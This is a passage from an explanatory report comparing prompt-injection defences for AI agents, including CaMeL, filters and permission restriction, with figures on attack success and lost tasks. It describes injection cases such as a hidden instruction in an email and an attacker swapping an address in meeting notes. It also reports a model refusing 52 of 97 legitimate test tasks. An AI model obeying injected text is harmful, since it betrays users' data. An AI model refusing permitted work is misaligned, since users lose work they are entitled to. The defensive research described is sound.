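Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an email assistant would, in most cases, lose little usefulness by planning first or using two models, because strangers' text shouldn't determine its actions anyway. Neither pattern protects the content of a reply, where a quarantined model can still promise a false refund or hide any private data it received, so the researchers recommend combining patterns. The firm could give its quarantined model only the sender's record, so the model would have nobody else's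 data to hide in the reply.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL in 2025 to close a gap in the two-model pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with their example. A user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to extract the address and send the document. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own, and the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

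CaMeL deals with this in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, calls the tools. It passes untrusted text to the quarantined model, which must return a particular type of value, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, these record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from others.
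4. Before each tool call, a policy that somebody wrote in advance checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. It might allow an email to a known address but ask the user about an unknown one.

In the appliance firm's case, the privileged model never reads the complaint, so the hidden instruction can't make it write a search for customer 20417. If her address reached a draft meant for someone else, a policy could still stop the software from sending that draft.

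This protection depends on complete tags. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks that falsified data succeeded 23.1% of the time against one version of CaMeL, partly because the software lost some of the tags. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time.

CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the privileged model has to write the program before the email is read. A long task can also fail at its last step, since CaMeL checks each policy only when the program calls a tool. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before it runs and sends a faulty one back for repair. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the burden of writing and maintaining the policies, and the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions.

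### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tasks models completed with and without CaMeL. One set of tasks concerned industrial equipment, and the other covered office work, banking and travel.

| Model | Industrial tasks without CaMeL | Industrial tasks with CaMeL | Office and other tasks without CaMeL | Office and other tasks with CaMeL |
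|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5's last two figures exclude the 52 of 97 tasks it refused to attempt, perhaps because the test resembles an attack. Most failures with CaMeL happened because another action turned out to be needed only after a tool had returned its result, and the program could no longer add one.

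Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models lose less. The results on office tasks support this, but on industrial tasks Fable 5 lost 21 percentage points while GPT-4.1 lost 17. GPT-5.5 lost 5 points on those tasks, which is within the margin of error. The tests used teams of agents with no data policies switched on, so a single assistant with strict policies could lose more or less.

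CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks on the office tasks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The few that still worked did so because one agent put text from a web page into its instructions to another, which treated that text as trusted. The appliance firm would create the same weakness if an agent that read complaints passed its summaries to an agent that issued refunds. Passing instructions and data separately stopped these attacks, but the models then completed slightly fewer tasks on average. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this test it completed fewer tasks for no gain in security. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and real attackers adapt to the defences they meet.

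### Filters, prompts and isolation compared

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revised its text after learning whether each attempt had worked. Some defences changed the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text. Others filtered the text before the model read it, and the rest restricted what the agent could do.

The filters did much worse against the adaptive attacker. With GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack in a standard set, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. PIGuard and another filter also cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Ma and colleagues rated marking untrusted text among the less effective defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Two other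 systems that restrict actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. Ma and several of these colleagues also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

Ma and colleagues give no figures for delay. *ToolFence* (2026) describes CaMeL as significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, measured the delay from several filters on an AI programming tutor, where the attackers are students trying to get complete solutions. The test used 369 attacks and 111 genuine questions, all synthetic:

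| Defence | Attacks let through | Genuine questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Maiorano's layered system | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard, a small classifier | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 milliseconds |
| NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 seconds |

If the appliance firm's filter blocked 16.2% of genuine emails, it would affect about 1,600 customers a month. Maiorano presents this as a trade-off and prefers the layered system for tutoring. But on a more permissive setting, NeMo Guardrails let through 2.4% of attacks and blocked no genuine questions, with about 200 milliseconds more delay. Prompt Guard, at a slightly different threshold, let through 40.7% of attacks and also blocked no genuine questions. Both did better than the layered system on everything except speed and, for NeMo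 Guardrails, price.

A student talking with a tutor will notice a delay of a second or two, but an email assistant can use slower, more accurate checks if the employee won't open the draft until an hour later. Accuracy also depends on language. Maiorano's layered system let through 25.1% of attacks in English but 73.5% in Portuguese, partly because its keyword patterns covered Portuguese poorly. The 171 attacks that got past the layered system did no harm in this test, because the tutor's own instructions or the model provider's filter stopped them all. The layered system was also meant to limit repeated attempts, but Maiorano tested each question separately, so the results don't show whether rate limits work.

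### Matching permissions to the task

*Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that designs that plan first sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. CaMeL's measured losses partly support this. One reply is that an agent needs permissions only for its current task. Progent works out the permitted tool calls from the user's request and can update them as the task proceeds, which may explain why its losses were so small in Ma and colleagues' tests.

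Restricting an agent's tools works less well when the user leaves the task open. Ma and colleagues compared precise requests, such as changing an address to one the user gives, with requests to pay a bill whose details are in a file and requests to do everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time for the vaguest requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use, kept the rate at 11% or less for all three. But for many of the vaguest requests it allowed only tools that read information, so the agent was safe largely because it couldn't do the tasks on the list.

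The objection therefore applies strongly to a general assistant that people ask to deal with whatever has come in. It applies much less to the appliance firm, which knows the assistant's jobs in advance and can set separate permissions for tracking, returns and complaints. The firm should not rely on the mail sorter alone to determine which set applies, because an attacker could word an email so that it is sorted into the category with the widest permissions. An employee could choose the category, or the firm could keep even the widest set narrow.

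Whether the firm should adopt CaMeL depends on how much a successful attack could still cost. At the earlier figures of 10,000 emails a month and 50p saved per usable draft, losing 5.4 percentage points of drafts, as GPT-5.5 did on the industrial tasks, would cost £270 a month, and losing 21.4 points, as Fable 5 did, would cost £1,070. With the search tool restricted, five successful attacks a month would cost about £50, so CaMeL would cost more than it could save. If the tool could open every record, CaMeL would easily pay for itself, but restricting the tool is much cheaper. The firm should repeat the calculation before it lets the assistant send replies or issue refunds on its own, because each successful attack could then do far more damage.
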